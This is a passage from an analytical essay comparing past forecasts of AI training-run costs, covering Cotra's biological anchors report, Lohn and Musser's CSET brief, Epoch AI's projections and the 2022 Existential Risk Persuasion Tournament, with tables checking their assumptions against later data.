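Carey and Pesenti expected spending on training runs to reach its limit within a few years. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, chose the same limit Carey had set for governments, 1% of GDP, but expected spending to take until about 2040 to reach it.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to estimate when transformative AI (TAI) might arrive. By TAI she meant software that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that she counted AI as transformative if it made the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her report was a draft, and she called its particular estimates "very much in flux" in the post announcing it, *Draft report on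 AI timelines*.

### The part that spending plays

Cotra's stand-in for the arrival date is the year in which somebody could afford the compute to train a single transformative model. That happens when

willingness to spend × FLOP per dollar ≥ compute required with 2020 methods ÷ later gains from better algorithms

Willingness to spend is the most a developer would pay for the largest training run in a given year.

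The compute requirement comes from "biological anchors", which are comparisons with the brain and with evolution. Cotra assumed that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a transformative model would need ten times that. Her middle estimates of the compute needed to train such a model run from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending mainly on whether it has to learn tasks that last seconds or years. She told Filan that all six anchors together span about 22 orders of magnitude.

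Because the requirement is so uncertain, the result is a probability of transformative AI by each year. Scott Alexander's 2022 review *Biological Anchors*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the main figures as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### Eight doublings

Cotra set out her spending forecast in Part 4 of the report. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes the main passages to compare them with the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament. In Cotra's forecast, the cost of the largest training run reaches $1 billion by 2025 and then doubles about every two years, to about $100 billion in 2040. Growth slows as spending approaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP. After that, spending rises only as fast as the economy, which Cotra assumed would grow 3% a year.

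US GDP in 2020 was about $21 trillion, and 1% of that is $210 billion. Spending that starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years would reach that level in 2040, after 7.7 doublings, or about 15 years. If the economy grows in the meantime, reaching 1% takes between eight and nine doublings, and the date moves to 2042.

The doubling time is less settled than this suggests. Growing from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years means doubling every 2.3 years, which Cotra rounded to two. Hadshar uses 2.5 years for the same input, in a comparison that Cotra reviewed. The table shows spending at both Cotra's and Hadshar's rates. In the table, spending stops growing abruptly at the cap, whereas in Cotra's forecast it levels off gradually.

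| Year | Largest run, doubling every 2 years | Largest run, doubling every 2.5 years | 1% of US GDP (2020 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $243 billion |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | $4 billion | $282 billion |
| 2035 | $32 billion | $16 billion | $327 billion |
| 2040 | $181 billion | $64 billion | $379 billion |
| 2045 | $440 billion (capped) | $256 billion | $440 billion |
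| 2050 | $510 billion (capped) | $510 billion (capped) | $510 billion |

At the slower rate, spending reaches the cap in 2047.

Carey projected that the US government would reach the same limit in 2023 or 2024. Cotra's date is nearly two decades later, almost entirely because Cotra projected slower growth, with costs rising tenfold only every 6.6 years after 2025.

### From $1 billion to $100 billion

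Cotra expected spending to grow much faster before 2025 than afterward. She guessed that the largest unpublished run of 2020 had cost $2 million to $8 million and used two to eight times the compute of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. To reach $1 billion by 2025, spending would have to double about every six months, which she thought was consistent with the recent pace and with what companies like Google could afford.

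She also thought it quite likely that somebody would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021, which is two doublings in a year. The same pace would have produced a $1 billion run in late 2023, so her 2025 figure allowed for some slowing. Spending still grew more slowly than she forecast. GPT-4, the record run of early 2023, cost perhaps $80 million at rental prices, the basis Cotra used.

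Cotra thought several companies were excited enough about deep learning to fund training runs costing a few hundred million dollars, based on promising research and very modest commercial value. She thought a $1 billion run was a little beyond what they would fund on that basis.

For the years after 2025, Cotra assumed that the prospect of training a transformative model would give companies a stronger motive to spend, and she considered how much one could raise. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. Their market values were about ten times their cash, close to $1 trillion. Cotra thought a company might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for such a project, or $100 billion to $500 billion. She expected these companies to grow as a share of the economy if AI kept improving, and concluded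 that one of them could spend hundreds of billions on a single project by 2040.

The final run would take only part of this. Cotra estimated that the whole project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the final run's compute, which left about $100 billion for the run itself. Cottier and colleagues' later figures for experiments and staff imply a fairly similar ratio of roughly 1.7 to 8.

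Carey limited spending to a year's research budget, whereas Cotra counted what a company could take from its cash and borrow. Borrowing alone came to 5 to 25 times Carey's limit. A research budget covers work that may never earn anything, but lenders and shareholders will finance a far larger sum if they expect it back.

### Why 1%

Cotra based her long-run cap on the Manhattan Project and Apollo. She estimated that the Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of a year's GDP, spread over five years, and that Apollo cost about 3.6% of a year's GDP over its four peak years. From these she assumed that spending on one training run could reach about 1% of the largest country's GDP.

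Both of Cotra's figures are higher than Stine's data imply. Her Manhattan Project figure would be right only if GDP had been about $130 billion, a little over half its 1944 level. Her Apollo figure averages 0.9% of GDP a year, more than twice the programme's actual peak of 0.4%.

The cap also allows total spending above 1% of GDP, because it applies only to the final training run. If the whole project costs 2 to 10 times as much as that run, a run at the cap implies a project cost of 2% to 10% of a year's GDP. The low end is close to Apollo's total, and the high end is several times the total for either Apollo or the Manhattan Project. Cotra priced compute at rental rates, so a developer that bought its chips and did not use them for other work afterwards could spend even more.

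Spending reaches Cotra's 1% cap in 2042. It would reach a cap of 0.4% of GDP in 2039 and a cap of 10% in about 2050. Changing the cap doesn't affect the probability of transformative AI in the years before spending reaches the lower of the two caps being compared. After that, the compute a developer can afford, adjusted for better algorithms, still grows about 1.8-fold a year on her assumptions, so a cap ten times higher brings the later dates forward by only about four years.

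Cotra told Filan that Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to know whether the chance of transformative AI by 2036 was at least 10%. On her path the largest run in 2036 costs about $45 billion, far below the cap, so the answer depends on the $1 billion starting point and how fast spending grows. Likewise, in Hadshar's comparison, the doubling time of spending made the largest difference to the model's results of all the inputs that the tournament also covered.

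### Too low or too high?

One argument against the cap follows from Cotra's definition of transformative AI. If a run costing 1% of GDP succeeded, and growth jumped at once from about 3% a year to 32%, enough to double output every two and a half years, the extra output would exceed the cost of the run in less than four months. Investors who believed this would have little reason to stop at 1%. The cap makes sense only if they doubt that the run will work, or expect other people to collect most of the gains.

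Some of the tournament's participants, whose median forecast for the largest run of 2024 was only $35 million, made a similar argument about the longer term. Hadshar reports that they thought an economic explosion driven by AI could push the ceiling arbitrarily high, and that a national or international project might pay for a very large run, possibly out of rivalry between the United States and China.

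One argument for a lower cap is that spending on both Apollo and the Manhattan Project peaked only briefly, and the United States spent far less on its many other large projects. A figure taken from the two most expensive examples shows what is possible under great pressure. Cotra presented 1% as a maximum, but her central forecast treats it as the normal level of spending from the 2040s onwards.

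Cotra's model doesn't require anyone to spend 1% of GDP every year, which weakens this objection. It requires only that some developer would be willing to spend that much once, in the year when it would be enough to train a transformative model. That is closer to the Manhattan Project than a permanent programme would be. But the company or state would still have to know, or strongly believe, that the training run would succeed, and the physicists of 1942 may have had better grounds for confidence than an AI developer would.

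Other tournament participants doubted that a single run was the right thing to forecast. They thought developers might train many parts separately and combine them, so total spending on AI could rise a lot while each run stayed small. They also thought runs longer than a few months were unwise. That limits how much compute anyone can buy for one experiment, because a shorter run needs more chips working at the same time to use the same amount of compute.

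Cotra used a wide probability distribution for the compute requirement, but single numbers for the price trend, the rate of algorithmic progress, the spending path and its cap. Marius Hobbhahn of the research organisation Apollo Research, quoted in Alexander's later review, thought this made the model overconfident. A range of 0.4% to 10% of GDP for the cap would have been easy to defend but would have made little difference before 2040. A range for the doubling time would have mattered more.

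The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model mostly restated the assumption that Moore's law would continue. That is a fair description of the years after spending reaches the cap. Spending then grows by 3% a year while a dollar buys about 32% more compute each year, so cheaper chips supply nearly all of the growth in physical compute. The description is much less accurate before 2040, when spending on Cotra's path grows slightly faster than chips get cheaper.

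### The 2022 update

In August 2022, after technology companies had suffered badly in that year's market downturn, Cotra thought a $1 billion training run by 2025 was "a little less likely" than when she wrote the report. She still moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040.

One reason is that compute was cheaper than she had assumed. She based her 2020 price on the V100, a chip that was already going out of date. Its successor, the A100, did two to three times as much work per dollar. Large companies also paid a half to a third of the rental price she had used. Developers were getting useful work out of their chips about half the time, up from a third.

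Multiplied together, these corrections mean that a dollar bought roughly 6 to 14 times as much compute as she had thought. A run costing $75 million to $170 million would provide the compute she had first expected from $1 billion. She could be less confident about the spending and still expect as much compute, or more. According to a reader of Astral Codex Ten who quoted her update, she attributed most of her changes to further thought and discussion, and few to events in the world.

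Cotra was right to lower the odds, since in 2026 the International AI Safety Report still put the cost of a leading model in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Her conservative forecast of $300 million for 2025 was more accurate.

### What later data did to the forecast

Tom Davidson's 2023 model keeps Cotra's basic structure and adds the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. According to Alexander, this moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox published a report card on Davidson's model, using Epoch AI's measurements of how fast AI's inputs had grown.

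Crox compared two estimates of growth in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. It grew about 2.5-fold a year in Davidson's model and about 12-fold a year in Epoch AI's data. The table compares Crox's figures with the yearly growth that Cotra's assumptions imply after 2025.

| Yearly growth | Cotra, after 2025 | Crox, from Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
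| Spending on the largest run | 1.4-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Compute per dollar | 1.3-fold | 1.35- to 1.6-fold |
| Gains from better algorithms | about 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Effective compute | about 2.4-fold | about 12-fold |

Alexander's second review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), draws on Crox's work. Alexander judged that Cotra and Davidson had been "pretty close" on willingness to spend and on the price of compute, and had more or less predicted the boom in data centres. He thought their main error was assuming algorithmic progress of 30% a year, when it ran at 200%. He puts the measured growth in effective compute at 10.7-fold and the growth they had expected at 3.6-fold. The 3.6 is probably a slip, because he also uses it for the measured growth in physical compute, and it is well above both Crox's 2.5 and the 2.4 that follows from Cotra's inputs.

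He is right that algorithms were the largest error. On a logarithmic scale, they account for just over half of the gap between 2.4-fold and 12-fold growth. But spending accounts for more than a third, so it is hard to call the spending forecast close. Cotra had costs quadrupling every year until 2025, which was too steep, and her path after 2025 is too shallow unless growth soon slows sharply. Her broader forecast has held up well. She expected companies to raise their spending by several orders of magnitude over two decades, at a time when Pesenti thought nobody could afford a nine-figure experiment.

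Cotra admitted that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input. Her chief source, a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program, had halved every 16 months. She expected slower progress on a transformative model because researchers couldn't measure their progress towards one directly, so she lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years. Later research found that gains come much faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to improve, than on easy ones like matching AlexNet. Even a 16-month halving time would have meant gains of only about 70% a year.

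Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. But by Crox's account, the new growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from his estimate, which he described as hard to ground in data, that AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research.

Crox also kept a spending limit. He calculated that growth at the current pace could last only until about 2030, because each leading company would then have to pay hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres to train the next models, and about as much again to serve them to customers. He thought this unlikely unless AI seemed very close to matching people across the board, so his version slows the growth of compute from 2025. This limit, based on the price of data centres, begins to constrain growth more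 than ten years before Cotra's cap does.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure might have determined what seemed a respectable answer, and that if Cotra had got algorithmic progress right, she might have adjusted something else to reach the same late date. Alexander replied that the Hernandez and Brown study was the only usable one at the time and that her other inputs were more or less correct. The reader pointed out that her 2022 update had found about five other ways to shorten the timeline, so she did have room to choose. Nothing in the record shows that she used that room to reach a respectable date. Adjusting the 1% cap would have helped little, since even a tenfold change moves the later dates by only a few years.

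In the same discussion, Alexander guessed that if investors abandoned AI, Google would buy its rivals' data centres cheaply, hire their researchers and continue after a delay of a year or two. If every large American company gave up, he expected China to reach the same point two or three years later. Another reader objected that investors would also stop paying for new chip factories, so the amount of compute added each year would stay about level. Cotra's forecast does not include such a reversal, because it assumes that spending rises every year until 2100.

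## Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, 2022: the Higgs boson, Apollo and the whole US economy

In *AI and Compute* (2022), Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser extended the growth in compute that OpenAI reported in 2018, estimated its cost, and noted when a single training run would cost as much as a giant laser, the search for the Higgs boson, a year of Apollo and finally the entire US economy. They set no cap on spending, whereas Cotra chose one and asked how long developers would take to reach it. They wrote the brief for CSET, the Georgetown research centre, and gave it the same title as OpenAI's post.

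### The trendline run

Lohn and Musser estimated training costs from the rental price of Google's TPU v3, a chip designed for AI. At its top advertised speed, the chip took about 57 hours to complete one petaflop/s-day, which cost about $450. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days to train, or $1.65 million at this price. According to the trendline, the largest model when GPT-3 was released should have used 20,000 petaflop/s-days and cost $9.4 million. The trendline doubled every 3.4 months and reached just over a million petaflop/s-days by the end of 2021. A run of that size would have cost more than $450 million.

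Nobody had trained such a model. It was what the largest run would have cost if the old growth had continued, and the dates for everything larger follow from it:

months after the end of 2021 = 3.4 × log₂(cost of the yardstick ÷ cost of the trendline run)

The table puts the trendline run at $460 million. The National Ignition Facility is a laser laboratory in California that studies nuclear fusion.

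| Yardstick | Cost | Doublings | Months after the end of 2021 | Date in the brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility | $3.5 billion | 2.9 | 10.0 | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | 4.8 | 16.5 | May 2023 |
| Apollo, one year at "2.2% of GDP" | $450 billion | 9.9 | 33.8 | October 2024 |
| US GDP in 2026, growing 3% a year from 2019 | about $26 trillion | 15.8 | 53.7 | June 2026 |

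All four dates are correct. Lohn and Musser thought even a run as expensive as the Higgs search was unlikely in the near term. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, if it hadn't already.

Lohn and Musser deliberately kept their prices low to avoid exaggerating. Chips rarely reach more than 30% to 50% of their advertised speed, and they thought GPT-3 had probably cost about $4.6 million. Basing the price on that figure would make every date in the table five months earlier.

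### Cheaper compute

The table assumes that compute never gets cheaper. Lohn and Musser found some support for this: cloud prices for the same chips had barely moved for years, and Nvidia's newest chip, the A100, offered only 5% more operations per dollar than its predecessor. Cotra's 2022 update credited the A100 with two to three times as much work per dollar. The figures differ mostly because newer chips train faster by using fewer bits for each number, a technique that Lohn and Musser expected to reach its practical limit soon.

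They also tested the effect of steadily falling compute prices. If the compute a dollar buys doubles every four years, the trendline crosses US GDP in November 2026 instead of June. If it doubles every two years, the trendline crosses in May 2027.

The delays are short because compute grows much faster than its price falls. If prices halve every 48 months, the cost of the trendline run doubles every 1 ÷ (1/3.4 − 1/48) = 3.7 months. If they halve every 24 months, it doubles every 4.0 months. Starting from the end of 2021, this puts the crossing in late October 2026 and late March 2027, a little earlier than the brief's dates. Those dates would fit if Lohn and Musser started the fall in prices about a year sooner. They added that even if compute per dollar doubled every year, the crossing would still come before 2030.

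### Apollo's 2.2%

The $450 billion figure for Apollo is a mistake. Lohn and Musser equate it with 2.2% of GDP, which they give as the programme's annual cost, citing Stine's report for the Congressional Research Service. In that report, 2.2% is Apollo's peak share of federal spending, and its share of GDP is 0.4%. The whole 14-year programme cost $98 billion in 2008 dollars, far less than the $450 billion they give for a single year.

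The error makes the Apollo benchmark 5.5 times too large, which is only two and a half doublings. At 0.4% of GDP, Apollo's peak year comes to about $82 billion, and the trendline passes it in February 2024, eight months sooner. Carey's rough 0.5%, which covers all of NASA, gives about $100 billion and a date in March 2024, seven months sooner. Applying the 2.2% to federal spending instead, about $6.8 trillion in fiscal 2021, gives $150 billion and May 2024. The correction therefore strengthens the case that the trend had to break soon, since it leaves a little over two years instead of nearly three.

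### Public science as a yardstick

Governments paid for the two physics projects without a war or a race to the Moon. Lohn and Musser cited the projects to show that $450 million for a training run was "not unobtainable", because governments had spent much more on basic science.

These figures are less useful as ceilings because they cover different kinds of costs. The $3.5 billion for the National Ignition Facility bought a laboratory that scientists use for years. The $13.25 billion for the Higgs search also paid for equipment that physicists kept using afterward. The price of the trendline run covers only chip rental during the run.

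GPT-4's hardware cost about ten times what renting it for the final training run would have cost. At the same ratio, a $450 million run needs about $4.5 billion of hardware, more than the National Ignition Facility cost. Measured by hardware cost, the trendline had already passed the cost of that facility when the brief came out, and it would have passed the cost of the Higgs boson search in mid-2022.

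Lohn and Musser did not compare training costs with any company's budget, although companies had trained most of the models the brief discusses. They thought a state could easily afford a $2 billion model, but they did not estimate what Google or Microsoft would pay.

### A trend that had already broken

Lohn and Musser were more tentative about whether the growth had already slowed. GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute projected by the trendline, which put it about eight months behind. Nvidia had estimated that a model with a trillion parameters would take 42,000 petaflop/s-days to train, or about $19 million. If somebody had released that model in October 2021, it would have been a year behind the trendline.

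Their own figures imply a much clearer break. They write that the 3.4-month doubling time continued "more or less uninterrupted" from AlexNet in 2012 to GPT-3 in 2020, and that compute rose 600,000-fold over that period. That is about 19 doublings in 92 months, or one every 4.8 months.

The brief's trendline also starts surprisingly low. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, used 1,860 petaflop/s-days in October 2017. Doubling every 3.4 months from there gives about 1.1 million by May 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. The brief's trendline reaches that level only 19 months later. GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, used only twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which put it about 300 times below that 3.4-month trend.

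So Lohn and Musser were right that the growth could not last, but they were mostly describing growth that had already ended. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* gives a doubling time of five to six months since 2010. The cost of a run grew more slowly still, at about threefold a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, compared with more than elevenfold on the trendline at constant prices.

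### The same premise at a slower rate

Early in 2022, Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla projected the growth of compute in Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends*. Citing both Carey's work and Lohn and Musser's, they accepted that spending cannot outgrow the economy for ever. They assumed that compute would at some point return to its slower pace before deep learning, doubling about every 20 months.

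To decide when, they repeated Carey's calculation with a doubling time of six months:

| Case | Compute gets ten times cheaper in | Extra years from specialised chips | Fast growth lasts another | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | very few | about 8 years | 75% |
| Middle of the road | 7 years | about 3 | about 12 years | 20% |
| Bullish | 4 years | about 6 | about 18 years | 5% |

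These durations fit Carey's limit for the US government. Going from $10 million to $200 billion takes 4.3 tenfold steps, or 8.3, 9.4 and 12.2 years at these rates, before adding anything for specialised chips. Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla said they were not forecasting spending, but their dates seem to be based on Carey's 1% of GDP.

Their median projection for the largest run of 2025 was 10^25.9 FLOP, or about 920,000 petaflop/s-days, which would cost about $420 million at the brief's price. Lohn and Musser's trendline had reached nearly the same amount of compute by the end of 2021. The median projection for 2030 was almost 600 times higher, which would cost about $250 billion at the same price, or roughly $50 billion if compute gets ten times cheaper every 12 years.

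Both groups agreed that spending must eventually stop growing faster than the economy, but one expected the trend to last two or three years and the other at least eight. Their different growth rates account for most of the gap. If GPT-3's $1.65 million training cost had doubled every six months at constant prices, the largest run would match the cost of the National Ignition Facility in December 2025, the cost of the Higgs search in November 2026 and US GDP in 2032.

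### Chips and traffic jams

Lohn and Musser gave two further reasons to expect a slowdown, one of which was the supply of chips. They estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year, and that by December 2025 a training run on the trendline would need every one of them continuously for three years. This assumes that each chip lasts three years. They acknowledged that 35 million is probably too high, because they applied the data-centre share of Nvidia's revenue to the number of chips it sold, and data-centre chips cost more than the rest. Even a tenfold error would move the date by only a year.

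But the supply limit adds little to the argument about money. A run of that size would cost about $8 trillion, so every budget in the table except the whole economy would run out first. Manufacturers can also make more chips if customers pay for them.

The other reason was the difficulty of using many chips at once. The largest models no longer fit on one chip. Nvidia and Microsoft's Megatron-Turing, with 530 billion parameters, needed 280 chips to hold a single copy. (Lohn and Musser count eight copies on 4,480 chips, but at 280 chips each there would be sixteen.) The chips have to pass results to one another, and at a large enough scale they spend much of their time waiting. Lohn and Musser called this "arguably the main impediment" to larger models but, unlike in their argument about money, gave no date for when it would limit them. They cited experts who doubted that developers could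 divide the work much further.

### From slower compute to better algorithms

Lohn and Musser concluded that future progress would "rely more on algorithmic innovation and applications than simply scaling-up compute usage". One of their examples was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which took a few weeks to train on 16 TPUs and probably cost tens of thousands of dollars. Another was Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had adapted to write computer code. They suggested that work of this kind might explain why GPT-4 was taking so long.

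A break in the compute trend is not enough to support this conclusion, because growth in compute can slow and still outpace everything else. The brief compares a 300,000-fold rise in compute between 2012 and 2018 with a 25-fold gain from better algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms supplied a fifth of the combined growth. If algorithms kept improving at that speed while compute slowed to the 4.1-fold yearly growth that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports for notable models since 2010, the algorithms' share would rise only to a little over a quarter. Even with the threefold yearly algorithmic gains that Crox used, it would stay below half.

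Lohn and Musser knew that better algorithms were unlikely to make up for the lost growth in compute, and they expected the growth to slow rather than stop. Their policy advice still relied heavily on the idea that talent would matter more than computing budgets.

### Advice on the National AI Research Resource

In 2021 the White House set up a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give American researchers computing power, data and training. Lohn and Musser supported wider access to compute, but thought the NAIRR could not match what the largest laboratories already used. They wanted it to teach researchers to design efficient algorithms and run modern AI systems, and to bring AI researchers together with specialists in fields such as distributed computing. They also recommended more visas for skilled immigrants, more computer science education, and, where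 security allowed, access to the largest models for vetted outside researchers.

In April 2023 Musser, Lohn and colleagues published a survey that tested part of this advice. CSET asked more than 400 AI researchers what held their work back, and more of them named talent than compute. Musser wrote in *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT*, an article in The Hill, that a majority would spend extra money on hiring and only a fifth would put compute first. He also noted that about three-quarters of the newest models in the database behind most graphs of rapidly growing compute were language models, while a smaller share of AI researchers focus on them.

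Gelles and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Democratization*, report that researchers who already used large amounts of compute were the exception and wanted more. The survey is therefore good evidence about what most researchers need, which is what matters for the NAIRR, but weak evidence about what advances the largest models, because the heaviest users do the work closest to building them. The case for training researchers doesn't depend on the forecast.

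The task force's final report, in January 2023, allocated the most money to computing. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot a year later, and CSET estimated that its first six computing resources were equivalent to about 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a fraction of what industry had. By September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 projects and the NSF was setting up a centre to run it, but it still had no permanent legal status, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. Ellen Zegura, an NSF official, says in FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda* that the agency will be "priced out" of the most powerful systems and should aim for the level below, which is close to what Lohn and Musser had expected.

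### Lohn in December 2023

Nearly two years after the brief, Lohn (2023) returned to the question in *Scaling AI* with data on newer models. He found that compute in the largest runs was still rising, but a line with a bend fitted the data far better than a straight one. The gaps between OpenAI's GPT models had roughly doubled each time, from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. He wrote that companies "appear to be more reluctant to increase their spending".

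This time he asked what a larger run would be worth, as Thompson and colleagues had done for image recognition. He took OpenAI's results on a set of programming problems and assumed that GPT-4 had cost $100 million:

| Spending on the training run | Share of attempts that solve the problem |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 64% |
| $100 million | 74% |
| $1 billion | about 80% |
| $1 trillion | 91% |

The record at the time was already 94.4%, achieved by using GPT-4 more cleverly. Lohn calculated that reaching it through scale alone would cost more than a quadrillion dollars.

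Some of these diminishing returns come from the test. No model can solve more than 100% of the problems, so the gains have to shrink as scores rise. In the same results, the failure rate falls from 36% to 26% to about 20%, or by roughly a quarter for each tenfold rise in spending. The curve is also based on 23 fairly easy problems, and Lohn noted that a small improvement might make a model much more valuable.

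He also gave a commercial reason for restraint. He estimated that the cost of running a model rises with the square root of its training cost, so a model that costs 100 times more to train costs ten times more to use. He also found that users of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, overwhelmingly downloaded small ones. Meta's smallest LLaMA model had 25 times as many downloads as its largest. But the most capable models were not on the site, as he acknowledged, and it was their customers whose payments could justify a larger training run.

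## The 2022 forecasting tournament: a record run of $35 million

A few months after Lohn and Musser's brief, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a large group of people to predict the cost of the largest AI training run. The question was one of 172 in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and dealt mainly with dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI.

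The tournament had 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on short-term questions, and the other 89 were experts on AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. They worked in teams, argued in writing, and summarised their reasons for each question. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Institute designed the process to encourage accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants could revise their figures until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

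### The forecasts

Question 46 asked how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. For each year, participants gave a central estimate, a low figure that they thought spending had a 5% chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 5% chance of exceeding. The table gives the superforecasters' median answer for each figure in 2024 and the doubling times that Hadshar calculated from their answers for 2024 and 2050. The last row follows from the first two.

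| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run by the end of 2024 | $10 million | $35 million | $70 million |
| Doubling time, 2024–2050 | 11.2 years | 8.4 years | 6.7 years |
| Implied largest run by 2050 | $50 million | $300 million | $1 billion |

The central figure for 2030 was $100 million and the high one was $250 million. The 8.4-year doubling time is an average of two quite different periods. Spending would double about every four years as it rose from $35 million to $100 million over six years, then every 12 or 13 years as it rose to $300 million in 2050, which is growth of less than 6% a year.

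On this path, spending would take a very long time to reach any of the ceilings in the earlier forecasts. If it kept doubling every 8.4 years, the largest run would reach Carey's $20 billion limit for companies in about 2101 and Cotra's limit of 1% of GDP in about 2190, a century and a half later than Cotra expected.

The experts' median for 2024 was $60 million. Their high figures for 2024 and 2050 imply growth of 19.5% a year, enough for a hundredfold rise by 2050, while the superforecasters' imply 11%. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines* notes that the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other subject. The experts' initial forecasts of training costs were well above the superforecasters'. During the discussions, the experts lowered their forecasts, which took them further from the actual outcome, while the superforecasters raised theirs slightly.

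Slow growth in spending pushes forecasts of when transformative AI might arrive much later. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' figures for spending, chip prices and algorithms into Cotra's model, the median date moved from about 2050 to about 2090. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar did the same with a 2023 Epoch AI model that estimates the compute required from measurements of how AI systems improve with scale. The median date moved from 2036 to 2065 with the superforecasters' figures and to 2052 with the experts'. Epoch AI had assumed that spending would grow by 34% to 91% a year, a range entirely above either group's.

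### Starting from the present

One team said its members had split between two methods. Some applied "a modest multiplier" to the cost of current projects, which produced the lower estimates, including the team's median. Others followed Cotra and produced higher estimates by assuming that spending would grow fast until it reached a limit set by the value AI had already shown, by company budgets or by the share of GDP that past megaprojects had taken.

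The first method requires knowing the present cost and how fast it is changing. One team thought training costs had stayed at about $10 million for several years, because AlphaZero, a DeepMind game-playing program from 2017, and PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, had cost about the same. Another pointed out that GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million, whereas continuing OpenAI's old trend would have required a run costing $200 million to $1.5 billion by 2021.

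These teams were right that the old trend had broken, but costs look flat only if the comparison starts with DeepMind's Go programs, which were far more expensive than most systems of their time. From GPT-3 in 2020 to a $10 million run in 2022, the cost roughly doubled. At the threefold yearly growth that Epoch AI later measured, the cost of a run would rise from $10 million in October 2022 to about $110 million by the end of 2024, three times the superforecasters' median.

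Still, $35 million was 3.5 times what that team thought a large run cost, and the increase was to happen in little more than two years, so the multiplier for 2024 was not especially conservative. The superforecasters were more extreme in assuming that growth would then slow to a fraction of its previous rate and stay slow for a quarter of a century.

### Budgets

One team cited Carey's post as a reason to expect low spending. It calculated that a run on the old trend would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the total budget of even the biggest companies. That is a good argument against the old trend but not for $35 million, which is less than a five-hundredth of Carey's company limit. A largest run of $1 billion or $10 billion in 2024 would fit Carey's result equally well.

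Another team thought "the days of 'easy money' may be over", since Meta and Google were cutting costs. But a company can cut costs overall and still spend more on computing, and the median forecast was only about 0.2% of the research budget that Carey had found for Google four years earlier. Microsoft had put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, nearly 30 times the superforecasters' median for the most expensive run by the end of 2024.

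The same team also mentioned the main budget argument for higher spending, which was that rivals "with deep pockets" had strong incentives to develop and sell AI. It didn't say how much those rivals could spend, which Cotra had tried to estimate in 2020.

### Returns

Several participants doubted that larger runs would be worth the money. One team suggested that perhaps researchers had only been showing off and companies were "about to come to their senses". The team also considered a less dismissive explanation, that companies had once spent too little, had since caught up, and were now getting less from each increase. Cheaper hardware would then roughly offset the cost of any bigger models they wanted.

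On the other side, one team noted that companies had barely begun to earn money from AI and would probably spend more as it created more value. Another expected the models of 2050 to be improved continually instead of trained in one go, which would make the cost of a single experiment hard to define. It also thought these models might produce a large share of the world's output, which could justify enormous spending by companies or states.

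The superforecasters as a group put little weight on that last possibility. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070 was 3.75%. They gave a 13% chance that AI able to replace human labour cheaply, or to change the world as profoundly, would exist by the same date. People with these views had no reason to expect Cotra's $100 billion runs. But a developer can justify a run of several hundred million dollars without an economic explosion if customers will pay somewhat more than that for the model, and none of the arguments for low spending included an estimate of what customers would pay.

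### Government projects

Forecasters raised the comparison with megaprojects mainly as a reason to expect higher spending. One team cited the Manhattan Project, the Large Hadron Collider particle accelerator and the international fusion reactor ITER, and thought the probability that a similar national or international programme would eventually appear for AI was "not small".

The forecasts barely reflect this argument. The high estimates allow for unlikely events, so they should account for a project of this kind, but the superforecasters' high figure for 2050 was only about $1 billion. That is less than a tenth of the $13.25 billion that Lohn and Musser gave for the Higgs search, and about 1% of Apollo's cost in 2008 dollars. Either most participants thought a state project had less than a 5% chance, or they set their high figures by scaling up their central ones.

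### Technical reasons

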